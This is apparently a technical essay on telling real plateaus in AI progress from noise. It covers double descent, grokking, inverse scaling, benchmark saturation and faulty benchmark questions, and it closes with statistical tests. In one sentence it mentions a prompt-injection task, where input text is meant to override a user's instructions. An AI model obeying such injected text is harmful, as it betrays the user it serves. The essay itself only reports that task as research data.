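Advice in other fields can come close to a first-failure rule. Bacteria that feed on a mixture of nutrients often use up one before starting on the next, so their growth looks like several stacked S-shaped curves. Mockaitis (2025), in *Mono and Polyauxic Growth Kinetic Models*, recommends comparing all the candidate numbers of curves and choosing the smallest number that minimizes an information criterion. But Mockaitis adds in the same sentence that the analyst should keep the lower number if the criterion "remains constant or begins to increase", which a reader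 could easily take as permission to stop at the first increase.

Mockaitis suggests using the method wherever S-shaped patterns occur, and some people describe AI progress as a stack of S-curves, one for each new technique. Each extra curve adds three constants to the model: its share of the total growth, its maximum rate and its starting delay. If growth came in three similar phases, two curves would have to cover all three, and the improvement in fit over one curve might be too small to outweigh the penalty for the extra constants. The analyst should therefore try three curves even if two score worse than one.

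### Double descent

When researchers apply the rule to experiments rather than curves, a step can be an increase in training time, network size, data, or the number of tokens an AI model may use on each attempt at a task. They have to pay for the next step before they know whether it will help. In several well-known experiments, performance stalled or got worse before it improved.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) give the broadest set of examples in *Deep Double Descent*. They trained versions of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They varied the width of the network's layers up to the standard size and trained each version for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). In the main experiment, they gave 15% of the training pictures a wrong label, chosen at random.

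As the networks got wider, their error on new pictures fell, rose to a peak and then fell again. The peak came at about the width where a network was just large enough to fit all its training labels, including the wrong ones. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network of this width can fit the labels in effectively only one way, and that doing so ruins its performance on new pictures. A wider network can fit the labels in many ways, and training tends to find one that memorises the wrong labels but still does well on new pictures. They note that theory supports this explanation for linear models, but that the mechanism in deep networks is still an open question.

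The peak also appeared with clean labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the error levelled off at about the same width and then fell, so a developer who stopped at the plateau would have mistaken it for a limit.

Nakkiran and colleagues found similar reversals along two other axes:

- **Training time.** With 20% wrong labels, the error of a large network fell, rose and fell again during a single run. In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the error at the end was lower than at the first low point. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training data, had a single low point, and for them stopping early was best. The smallest networks improved throughout.
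- **Amount of data.** For some sizes of translation network, 18,000 training sentences gave worse results than 4,000. More data generally reduced the error, but it also moved the peak towards larger networks, so a network that had been past the peak could end up on it.

To connect these results, "Deep Double Descent" defines a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. Wider networks and longer training both increase it. The paper hypothesizes that more complexity helps when this number is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may hurt when the two are close. It doesn't define "close" precisely, so a developer can't use the hypothesis to predict exactly how long a period of worsening performance will last.

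*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back to about three decades before its rediscovery and reproduces it in a linear model. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers no longer expect double descent when they use early stopping, and it generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models. A forecaster therefore has little reason to attribute a dip in frontier AI models' scores to double descent.

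Error can rise again after the second descent. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* reports that this happens at large widths when there are enough wrong labels relative to the number of examples, and that networks of intermediate width then do best. A developer who took double descent as a reason always to keep increasing width would go past the best width in these cases.

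### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found a much longer delay. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with about 400,000 parameters to complete tables of arithmetic. Their best-known example was division modulo 97, which uses the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps back to 0 after 96. They trained the network on half the possible equations and tested it on the other half.

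The network answered its training equations almost perfectly after fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of learning on the test equations until about 100,000 steps, but its accuracy on them was close to perfect by about 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late jump "grokking".

The test loss would have been even more misleading than the accuracy. It rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before falling again. Even a developer who let the run continue to ten times the step where the loss had been lowest so far would have stopped at about step 1,000, when the network had only memorised its training equations.

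Power and colleagues chose conditions that made the delay conspicuous. For this run they left out weight decay, a technique that steadily shrinks a network's weights and greatly helped it learn the general rule. Long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to learn the rule within its allotted steps. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more nearly together. In a related task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the median learning time rose by 40–50% for each percentage point of data removed when the training set was 25–30% of the table. At that rate, removing five points would make learning take five to eight times as long.

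Some tasks never produced the jump in test accuracy. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network failed to learn the rule within its allotted steps even when the training set contained 95% of the table. During the delay, such a task looks the same as one the network will eventually learn, with high training accuracy and poor test accuracy. Power and colleagues can't say what another million steps would have done, so this isn't proof of a limit, but it does show that a long wait can end without improvement.

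*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) later induced grokking with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. The paper attributes grokking to the size of the network's weights. Large weights can fit the training data, but test error is lowest at an intermediate size, so a network can have almost no training error long before its weights reach that size. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found the same delay in methods as simple as linear regression. These results suggest that a long plateau depends on conditions researchers can change, and isn't fixed by the task.

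### Sparse parity and hidden progress

A network may also be making steady progress internally while its score is flat. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied a puzzle called sparse parity. Each example is a random string of n values, all +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the values at k fixed positions, which the network isn't given. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

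A nearly correct solution to the puzzle does no better than random guessing. If a network multiplies two of the right values and one wrong one, its answers are correct exactly half the time. The error therefore stays near 50% for a long time and then drops quickly to zero. Barak and colleagues proved that, for an idealised version of the network, the error stays at 49% or more for almost the whole time before the network solves the puzzle.

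They tested 15 network designs with n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4. With a suitable learning rate, at least 5 of 25 attempts at each combination succeeded within 100,000 steps.

Barak and colleagues showed that training gradually strengthens the network's weights on the right positions from the start, although the loss and error don't reflect this. If the network were searching for those positions at random, some attempts should succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million repetitions of one experiment. The time needed also depended mostly on the network's starting weights and much less on the examples it happened to receive. In two of the 15 designs, the error fell steadily from the beginning, with no plateau.

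Caballero and colleagues returned to the puzzle in 2026 with n = 40 and k = 4, averaging 100 runs per point. Their unified scaling law predicted results beyond the drop, but only if some of the points used for fitting were close enough to it. This agrees with their earlier result for four-digit addition. An analyst who has only the flat part can fit a horizontal line perfectly, but cannot predict when the drop will come, whichever curve they choose.

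### Inverse scaling that turned U-shaped

Larger language models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find such tasks. It received more than 80 entries, and the organisers recognised 11 tasks, which they had tested on several families of models with up to 280 billion parameters.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the tests on Google's PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original tests. On six of the 11 tasks, accuracy first fell with size and then rose again. It kept falling on four and rose throughout on one.

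Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. In Redefine, one question asks for the first digit of "998+109" and says to treat it as text, so the answer is 9. An AI model that does the addition gets 1,107 and answers 1. Under their hypothesis, which they didn't test directly, a small model can do neither task and guesses, a medium-sized one does the distractor task, and a large enough one can ignore it. Redefine was one of the four tasks on which PaLM kept getting worse, but adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the decline.

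The recovery was often modest. On several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest, or scored close to chance. The upturn also depended heavily on the 540-billion-parameter model, because there were only four model sizes. The six U-shapes are good evidence that a downward trend can reverse, but weak evidence about how far it will recover.

Performance can also improve with model size at first and then get worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the prize organisers' paper, describes this pattern on a prompt injection task, where the input contains text meant to override the user's instructions. The first-failure rule would have worked well there, at least over the sizes tested.

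These experiments don't show how often a stalled trend recovers. Researchers wrote about them because something surprising happened, and they rarely publish a paper about a run that stalled and never recovered. The 11 prize tasks come closest to a fair sample because Wei and colleagues tested all of them, but the organisers had selected tasks on which larger models did worse.

### Larger token budgets

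Evaluators face the same decision when they set a token budget, the amount of text that an AI model may read and write while attempting a task. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks with a budget of one million tokens, and each of the remaining tasks needs at least three million. Doubling the budget to two million won't increase the number of tasks solved, but doubling it again to four million may increase it a lot. An evaluator who stops at two million will report 40% as the model's limit, when it is only the limit at that budget.

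Scores can also rise smoothly with the budget, in which case the last measured score is only a lower bound. Caballero and colleagues found that their broken power law could extrapolate performance against the compute an AI system uses while working on a task, as well as against training compute. Breaks can therefore also occur as the compute used on a task increases, and the evaluator should report the budget with the score.

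### How often noise triggers a false stop

All of these reversals were real changes in performance. But measurement error often triggers a first-failure rule even when progress is steady. In the earlier example of a 500-question benchmark, a score of 80% had a standard error of 1.79 points. Suppose each new AI model is truly 2 points better than the last and every score has this standard error.

The measured gain is the difference between two scores, and both contain errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gain is

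√(1.79² + 1.79²) = 2.53 points

The true gain is 2/2.53 = 0.79 standard errors above zero. A normally distributed value falls at least that far below its average 21% of the time, so the measured gain will be zero or negative in about one step in five.

Over five steps the rule has five chances to fail. If the steps were independent, the probability that at least one showed no gain would be

1 − 0.785⁵ ≈ 70%

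The true probability is higher, because neighbouring steps share a score. If the third model gets a lucky score, the step from the second to the third looks too large and the step from the third to the fourth looks too small. Bad luck has the opposite effect. Measured gains therefore tend to alternate between too large and too small, which makes an unbroken run of gains less likely than if the steps were independent. For two steps, the chance that at least one shows no gain is 42%, rather than 38%. For five steps, the chance is at least 70%.

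A forecaster who declares the trend over at the first score that fails to rise will therefore probably do so within five releases, even though the models are improving by 10 points. Using 2,000 questions instead of 500 would halve the standard error and lower the chance of a false stop to about 6% per step, but the chance over five steps would still be at least 25%. The risk is lower if all the models answer the same questions, because some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out, and higher if the questions come in groups of near-copies.

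### Patience and what to compare with

The usual remedy is to increase patience, the number of successive steps without improvement that a rule allows before stopping. The first-failure rule has a patience of zero. The effect of patience also depends on whether improvement means beating the previous score or the best score so far.

The table shows how likely each rule is to signal an end to improvement within the first three scores of a series on the same benchmark, both when the true gain is 2 points a step and when it is zero.

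| Rule | True gain of 2 points a step | No true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first score no higher than the previous one | 42% | 83% |
| Stop after two successive scores, each no higher than the one before | 1% | 17% |
| Stop after two successive scores that don't beat the best so far | 3% | 33% |

Tolerating one failure removes nearly all the false stops, but it also makes a real plateau harder to detect. Comparing each score with the best so far is a reasonable compromise. On a plateau, a score always has an even chance of beating the previous one, so random ups and downs keep resetting the count of failures. New records become rarer as the series grows. After nine scores with no true gain, the tenth has only a one in ten chance of beating them all. But one score that is too high by chance can hide real progress for several steps. If true progress is 2 points a step, a score that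 is 3.6 points too high takes two steps to overtake.

Evaluators can also require a minimum gain, so that a tiny lucky rise doesn't reset the count. This requirement makes false stops more common. On the same benchmark, requiring a rise of at least 1 point raises the chance that a single step fails from 21% to 35%. It can also hide slow progress, because if each step brings 0.4 points, no step meets the requirement, although ten steps bring 4 points. The evaluator can avoid this by leaving the reference score unchanged until a new score beats it by the full minimum, so that small gains add up until they count.

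A patience of one or two steps deals with noise but doesn't help much against a real reversal. The network that learned division needed a patience of about 100,000 steps, and nobody could have derived that number from its early results. A fixed budget, set before the experiment starts, prevents a bad patch from ending the run. But the run uses the whole budget even when it is hopeless, and the budget can still be too small. Power and colleagues used 100,000 steps for most of their experiments, and they saw the whole jump in the division task only because they allowed that run 1 million.

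Measurements other than the headline score can also help. Barak and colleagues found internal measurements that rose steadily while the error stayed flat. But they could work out what to measure because they knew the solution to their puzzle, and it is much harder to work out what to measure in a large language model. Loss isn't a reliable substitute, since in the grokking experiment it got worse while accuracy barely moved.

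### The case for stopping early

The cost of waiting to see whether a trend recovers depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Training a small network for an extra thousand steps costs almost nothing. But if each run in a scaling series uses ten times as much compute as the last, the next run will use about nine times as much as all the earlier ones together. A developer who saw no gain from the last tenfold increase has a good reason to spend the money on something else, even if the trend might recover.

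Some limits are real. Nakkiran and colleagues trained medium-sized networks that reached their lowest error partway through training and then got worse, so stopping early would have given a better result. Someone who answers every disappointing result with "the next step may be different" can never be proved wrong, because there is always another step. To make the claim testable, they have to say in advance how many steps without a gain would change their mind.

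A developer can stop spending on a training run without concluding that progress is over, because they can save the network's weights and resume later if new evidence makes it worthwhile. A forecaster usually doesn't pay for the next AI model, so waiting for one or two more results only takes time. It therefore makes sense for the forecaster to be more patient than the developer, and to treat a developer's decision to stop as evidence of a limit only if the reason wasn't cost.

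## What counts as a plateau

Someone who says AI progress has plateaued may mean any of six things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

| Sense | Definition | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Full test | The best AI models score about as high as the test allows | They tie near the test's true maximum, while a harder test still separates them |
| Finite ceiling | The fitted curve approaches a value that it never passes | All near-equal fits put the ceiling in a narrow range, and later results stay below it |
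| Passed inflection point | Growth per unit of time or scale has peaked | Gains rise and then fall, by more than the noise |
| Lower slope | The trend has a break, after which it rises more slowly | A line with a break predicts later results better than a line without one |
| Record gap | No new release has beaten the best score for some time | The wait is longer than earlier waits would lead one to expect |
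| Exhausted input | More of one input, such as pretraining compute, no longer helps | Raising that input alone brings no gain, while raising another does |

### Slowing down without stopping

Growth on a logistic curve is fastest at the inflection point, so a forecaster who has correctly identified that point may still have most of the fast growth ahead. Suppose a benchmark has a ceiling of 100%, and its best score is rising at 20 points a year when it passes 50%. The score reaches 69% after one year, 83% after two and 92% after three. The first year's gain of 19 points is almost as large as the peak annual rate.

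The inflection point also depends on the axis. If a time horizon follows a logistic curve, the number of hours gained each month peaks when the horizon reaches half its ceiling, which is the inflection point on a linear axis. But the doubling time lengthens from the start, so the same curve has no inflection point on a logarithmic axis.

A trend can slow down forever without having a ceiling. If a score rises with the logarithm of compute, each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before, but every doubling adds the same number of points.

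A break to a lower slope needn't imply a ceiling either. Suppose AI models have a horizon of 40 hours, and its doubling time suddenly lengthens from 3.6 months to 7.2. Two years later the horizon is about 400 hours, far below the 4,100 it would have reached on the old trend but still ten times where it started. The monthly gain in hours halves at the break and returns to its pre-break level after 7.2 months.

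The time between records depends on release schedules and on the measure. A developer that improves its models every month but releases one a year will produce long flat stretches on a chart of records. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra set a record of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra also set a record on the mathematics version, but on the software engineering version it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Anyone following only software would have seen no new record from that release.

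### When the top scores bunch together

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies how often benchmarks become saturated. It calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best AI models and those models are close to the highest possible score. If only the first condition holds, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because its scores may still separate better models.

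To measure this they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a benchmark of n questions:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/√(s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n)

saturation index = e^(−R²)

R is the gap between the two scores divided by an estimate of the gap's standard error. When the gap is small compared with the noise, R is close to zero and the index is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues used √n in their estimate, where the usual standard error has n, so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate their results.

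Replacing √n with n in the standard error can greatly change the saturation index. Suppose the best AI model scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions and the fifth best scores 76%. With √n, the standard error of the gap is 12.4 points and the index is 0.90, which counts as very high saturation. With n, they fall to 2.6 points and 0.10, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried n on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class out of five. The ranking of the benchmarks changed much less (a correlation of 0.92), so it is more trustworthy than any count of saturated benchmarks.

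They applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that major developers had used in at least five reports. Of the 60, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, their threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

Age and the number of questions predicted saturation most consistently when they analysed all the features together:

- **Age.** The share of saturated benchmarks was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old. Taken alone, this trend was not statistically significant.
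- **Number of questions.** Larger benchmarks had lower indices. Part of this follows from the formula, since the same scores of 80% and 76% on 5,000 questions give an index of 0.72 instead of 0.90. But a larger test does separate close competitors better, so the advice to write more questions is sound.
- **Who wrote the questions.** Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of similar age. The groups differed in age, though, which makes the comparison less certain.

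Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

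A more basic limitation is that the index uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling, so the leading AI model is at the ceiling by definition. The index therefore measures only how closely the top scores bunch together, and can't distinguish a test that the top models have nearly solved from one that is too hard for all of them.

Akhtar and colleagues warn that a benchmark can have a high saturation index even when scores are low. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematics problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. By the formula above, this benchmark has an index of 0.78, which counts as high saturation, although 97% of its problems remain unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues would call it stagnated.

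### Faulty questions and false ceilings

The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%. If correct answers to some questions earn no credit, scores level off early however good AI models become.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, is the best-documented case. An AI model receives a bug report and the code of an open-source project, and writes a fix. The model passes if its fix passes tests it can't see. OpenAI built this version of the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

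By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in at least 59.4%, or about 82 problems:

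- In about 49, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
- In about 26, the tests checked for extra features. One bug report described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- About 7 had other faults.

If nobody can pass those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the ceiling is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the 500 problems, but o3 could solve them consistently, so they are unlikely to lower the ceiling much. Some of the 82 may be passable with a lucky guess, which would raise the ceiling slightly.

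The apparent slowdown looks different if the ceiling is 83.6% rather than 100%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% closed about two thirds of the remaining gap to 83.6%, but only about a quarter of the gap to 100%.

A score above 83.6% would mean an AI model had passed some of the faulty problems. It might have guessed the missing requirements, the engineers might have been too strict in judging the problems, or the model might have seen the solutions during training. OpenAI found signs of the last. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one, it recalled that a later version of the software had added a setting that the tests required but the bug report didn't mention. OpenAI then probed three AI models from different developers, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when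 given only a problem's identification number.

Remembered solutions can also hide a lack of ability at scores below the ceiling. Suppose two AI models have the same score, with 400 problems passed. If the first passed only sound problems and the second passed 31 faulty ones from memory, the first solved 96% of the 418 sound problems and the second solved 88%.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, had faults on a larger scale. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected set of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If no AI model could have earned credit on any of those 19, the highest possible score on the original Tier 4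 was 62%.

In January, the record was 31%, well below 62%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before it*. At that stage, faulty problems would have slowed measured progress but not stopped it. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Both scores are above the highest score the original set may have allowed. The rise from 31% to 88% reflects both better AI models and a repaired test, so it can't be used as a growth rate.

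Testing conditions can limit scores in the same way. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading software had been rejecting correct answers to one problem. Five versions of OpenAI's models had solved it, so the fix raised each one's score on a set of 48 problems by about 2 percentage points.

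### Too few hard tasks

A test can also run out of hard enough tasks without its score levelling off. METR announced a 16-hour limit of this kind in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker. Above 16 hours, the fitted curve can cross 50% at a length where there are hardly any tasks, so a few passes and failures can make the estimate very large, very small or anything between.

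Suppose two AI models have horizons of 40 and 80 hours, and METR's curve has the same slope as in the earlier examples (β = 0.6). They pass 69% and 80% of 16-hour tasks. If the test's longest tasks are ten independent ones of that length, each pass rate has a standard error of 13 to 15 points. The test can't reliably detect the 11-point difference, so a doubling of the horizon could look like no progress, or like a fall. Adding enough longer tasks would make such differences measurable.

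### One input runs out

Raising a single input usually brings smaller and smaller gains, because the other inputs become the limit. Suppose an AI model's loss is

1.5 + 0.3·N^(−0.3) + 0.3·D^(−0.3)

where N is its size and D the amount of training data, both as multiples of today's. If developers raise N and leave D at 1, the loss approaches 1.8. After a thousandfold increase in size, the next tenfold lowers the loss by only 0.019. Ten times as much data would lower it by 0.15, about eight times as much. A forecaster who saw only the series of ever larger AI models would find a finite ceiling on performance, and would be right about that series and wrong about AI.

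The floor that Großmann and colleagues found for larger networks trained on a fixed set of materials is a real case.

Outsiders can rarely run this test on frontier AI models, because developers change many inputs at once and publish few details. Claims that scaling has stalled often concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Even if those claims are correct, later stages of training may continue to improve models.

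### Successive S-shaped curves

Even if every technique follows an S-shaped curve, overall progress can continue if developers switch to a new technique whenever an old one levels off. Equal S-curves at regular intervals produce roughly a straight line if their contributions add up, or roughly exponential growth if each new technique multiplies the total by the same factor.

Ge and colleagues built their main argument for a coming plateau on multiplication. (The single sigmoid was a separate fit.) They split the time horizon h into base ability b and reasoning ability r, which comes from training an AI model to work through a problem in steps before answering:

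h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Here d is the release date, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for AI models without reasoning training. In the paper's preferred version, b and r each follow a logistic curve. Fitting these curves to METR's passes and failures puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026.

Ge and colleagues read the first date as support for their account, in which base ability levelled off because further scaling cost too much, and reasoning then became the main source of progress. But a logistic curve rises fastest at its inflection point, so their fit has base ability improving fastest, in hours per month, two months after the first reasoning model came out. And if developers limited scaling because of cost, that isn't evidence that more data or larger models had stopped helping.

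The second date is a forecast. The newest AI model in their data came out in November 2025, so every reasoning model they used came out before the fitted inflection point, and data from before that point give little information about the ceiling.

### What the theorem shows

To explain how such a product behaves, Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a simpler one. It has k logistic components, with inflection points at regular intervals of α, where α is at least 2:

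f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)· … ·σ(x − kα)

The theorem describes three periods:

1. Before x = 0, f grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kx) to within a factor of 5.
2. Between x = 0 and the last inflection point, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²).
3. After the last inflection point, f lies between ¼ and 1, so it can never again grow more than fourfold.

(One inequality in the proof points the wrong way. Multiplying the factors directly gives at least 0.43 in the third period, so the bound of ¼ still holds.)

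The pattern follows from the components' growth rates, which add up because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Each component grows at the rate 1 − σ(x − iα), the share of its ceiling it has yet to reach. This rate starts near 1 and approaches zero as the component levels off, so the total rate falls from k to zero, dropping by about 1 for each component.

With three components, inflection points at years 4, 8 and 12, and x in years, the formula gives these values:

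| Year | Components past their inflection point | Doubling time | Total as a share of its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.8 months | less than a billionth |
| 6 | 1 | 4.2 months | 0.03% |
| 10 | 2 | 8.3 months | 10% |
| 14 | 3 | 68 months | 88% |

From year 6 to year 10, the oldest component rises only from 88% to almost 100% of its ceiling, while the total grows 400-fold. A component can therefore be flat while the total grows quickly. But the doubling time lengthens throughout, well before the total comes near its ceiling.

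METR's trend has instead sped up since 2024, with doubling times getting shorter. The theorem's product can't accelerate like this because all its components grow from the beginning, but the formula that Ge and colleagues fitted can, because of the "1 +" in front of the reasoning term. That factor stays at 1 and adds nothing to the growth rate while reasoning is negligible, then speeds up growth for a time when reasoning takes off. The theorem therefore explains the end of their fitted curve better than it explains the recent acceleration.

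### Who decides how many components there are

The obvious objection to Ge and colleagues is that their plateau follows from fixing the number of components in advance. Any product of two logistic curves levels off once both curves do, whatever the data. If a new component arrived each time an old one levelled off, the total would grow exponentially for as long as new components kept arriving.

Ge and colleagues accept this. They write that a plateau without major breakthroughs is "baked into" their model, and leave it to others to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely. They also point out that METR's exponential depends on the assumption that breakthroughs will keep coming. That is fair, but their data isn't enough to estimate how often to expect one, since only one new component appears in the whole series.

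Ge and colleagues' fit implies a limit for the two components it includes. It puts reasoning at half its ceiling on 6 June 2026 and base ability above half of its own, so the projected horizon can never exceed four times its value on that day. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July, and that exponential, starting from o3's 110 minutes and doubling every 207 days, reaches about 7 hours by 6 June. The limit is therefore about 30 hours.

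GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours is already above that, although the margin of error is wide and METR has changed its tasks. If the excess is real, a third component may have appeared, or the fit may have set the ceiling for reasoning too low. We can't distinguish between these explanations using only horizons and release dates.

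## Tests that separate a plateau from noise

Finding no statistically significant growth in a series of scores does not show that growth has stopped, because the series may be too short or too noisy to reveal continued growth. To show a plateau, an analyst needs a confidence interval for the growth rate that excludes every rate large enough to matter.

### An upper limit on growth

Suppose a developer releases six AI models three months apart, and an evaluator tests each one on 500 questions. They all score near 80%, so each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The slope of a least-squares line through the six scores has a standard error of

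s = σ/√Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where σ is the standard error of one score, tᵢ are the release dates in years and t̄ is their average. The sum is 1.09 here, so s is 1.7 points a year. If the measured slope is 1 point a year, its 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 4.4. The analyst can't reject zero growth, but they can't reject 4 points a year either, and that rate would take the score from 80% to 100% in five years.

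An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the plateau. The analyst first chooses δ, the smallest growth rate that would matter, and declares a plateau only if the data reject growth of δ or more. At the 5% level, the condition is

b + 1.645·s < δ

where b is the measured slope. The full version of the test also requires b − 1.645·s to be above −δ, which rules out a decline of the same size. Meeting both conditions is the same as having the whole 90% interval between −δ and δ.

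If δ is 3 points a year, the six models fail the test, because the upper limit of 1 + 2.8 = 3.8 is above δ. The same slope measured with 5,000 questions per model would pass, with an upper limit of 1.9. With δ at 3, the possible results are as follows.

| 90% interval (points a year) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | Growth that matters |
| 1 to 5 | Growth, but perhaps too slow to matter |
| 1 to 2 | Growth that is too slow to matter |
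| −1 to 2 | Plateau |
| −2 to 5 | Undecided |

People who announce a plateau because growth is "not significant" often have an interval like the one in the last row. Whether they do depends on the test's power, the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. If the six models were improving by 3 points a year, an ordinary significance test would detect this only 42% of the time. The equivalence test can lack power too. If true growth were zero, these six models would pass it only 54% of the time.

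The analyst should choose δ before seeing the scores and publish it with the result, because almost any trend counts as a plateau if δ is large enough. The ECI has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so someone who set δ at 14 could declare a plateau while the index was still rising by 10 points a year.

### How many questions a 2-point gain needs

The same problem affects a comparison between two AI models. In the earlier example, with 500 questions and scores near 80%, the standard error of the difference was 2.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 5 points. A real 2-point gain would be statistically significant only about 12% of the time. When it was, the measured gain would be at least about 5 points, or 2.5 times the real gain.

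The number of questions needed for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%. For rates of 79% and 81%, n is about 6,300. For a 4-point gain, n would be about a quarter of that.

### Pairing, repeated runs and related questions

That formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, but evaluators usually give both models the same questions, so some of the luck cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows evaluators how to do the statistics for such comparisons, with examples from tests of mathematics and coding, and recommends working with the difference on each question. The standard error of the paired difference is

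√((u + v − (u − v)²)/n)

where u is the share of questions that only the newer model answers correctly, and v is the share that only the older one does. Suppose u is 6% and v is 4%, which gives a gain of 2 points. The standard error on 500 questions falls from 2.5 points to 1.4, and the evaluator needs about 2,000 questions instead of 6,300. Pairing costs nothing, but the evaluator needs the answer to every question and not just the two published totals.

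Repeated runs reduce the noise that arises when an AI model answers a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. In the paired example, each question contributes a variance of about 0.10 to the difference. If 0.08 of this comes from variation between attempts, averaging four attempts reduces that part to 0.02 and the total to 0.04. About 780 questions are then enough. But four attempts at each question add up to about 3,100 attempts per model instead of 2,000, so writing more questions is more efficient when it's possible. Repeated runs reduce the noise in a single score only slightly, because most of its variance usually comes from the questions themselves.

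Related questions work in the opposite direction. If questions come in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)·r

Suppose the 500 questions consist of 100 texts with five questions each, and the paired differences within a text have a correlation of 0.2. The factor is then 1.8, so the evaluator needs about 3,500 questions instead of 2,000. Miller also recommends clustered standard errors, which make this correction by treating each group as the unit of sampling.

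| Design | 95% margin with 500 questions (points) | Chance of detecting a 2-point gain | Questions needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sets of questions | 5.0 | 12% | 6,300 |
| Same questions, paired | 2.8 | 29% | 2,000 |
| Paired, four runs each | 1.7 | 61% | 780 |
| Paired, one run, groups of five | 3.7 | 18% | 3,500 |

None of these designs removes noise from training. Scores can rise and fall between checkpoints, the copies of an AI model that developers save during training, so the final score depends partly on when training stopped. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 375 open-weight language models and 30 benchmarks. Benchmarks with less noise gave smaller errors in scaling-law predictions, and averaging the results of several checkpoints consistently helped. Outsiders can't do this for most frontier models because developers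 rarely release the checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues also found that leaving out the noisiest parts of a benchmark could make the overall score more reliable, so adding questions doesn't always help.

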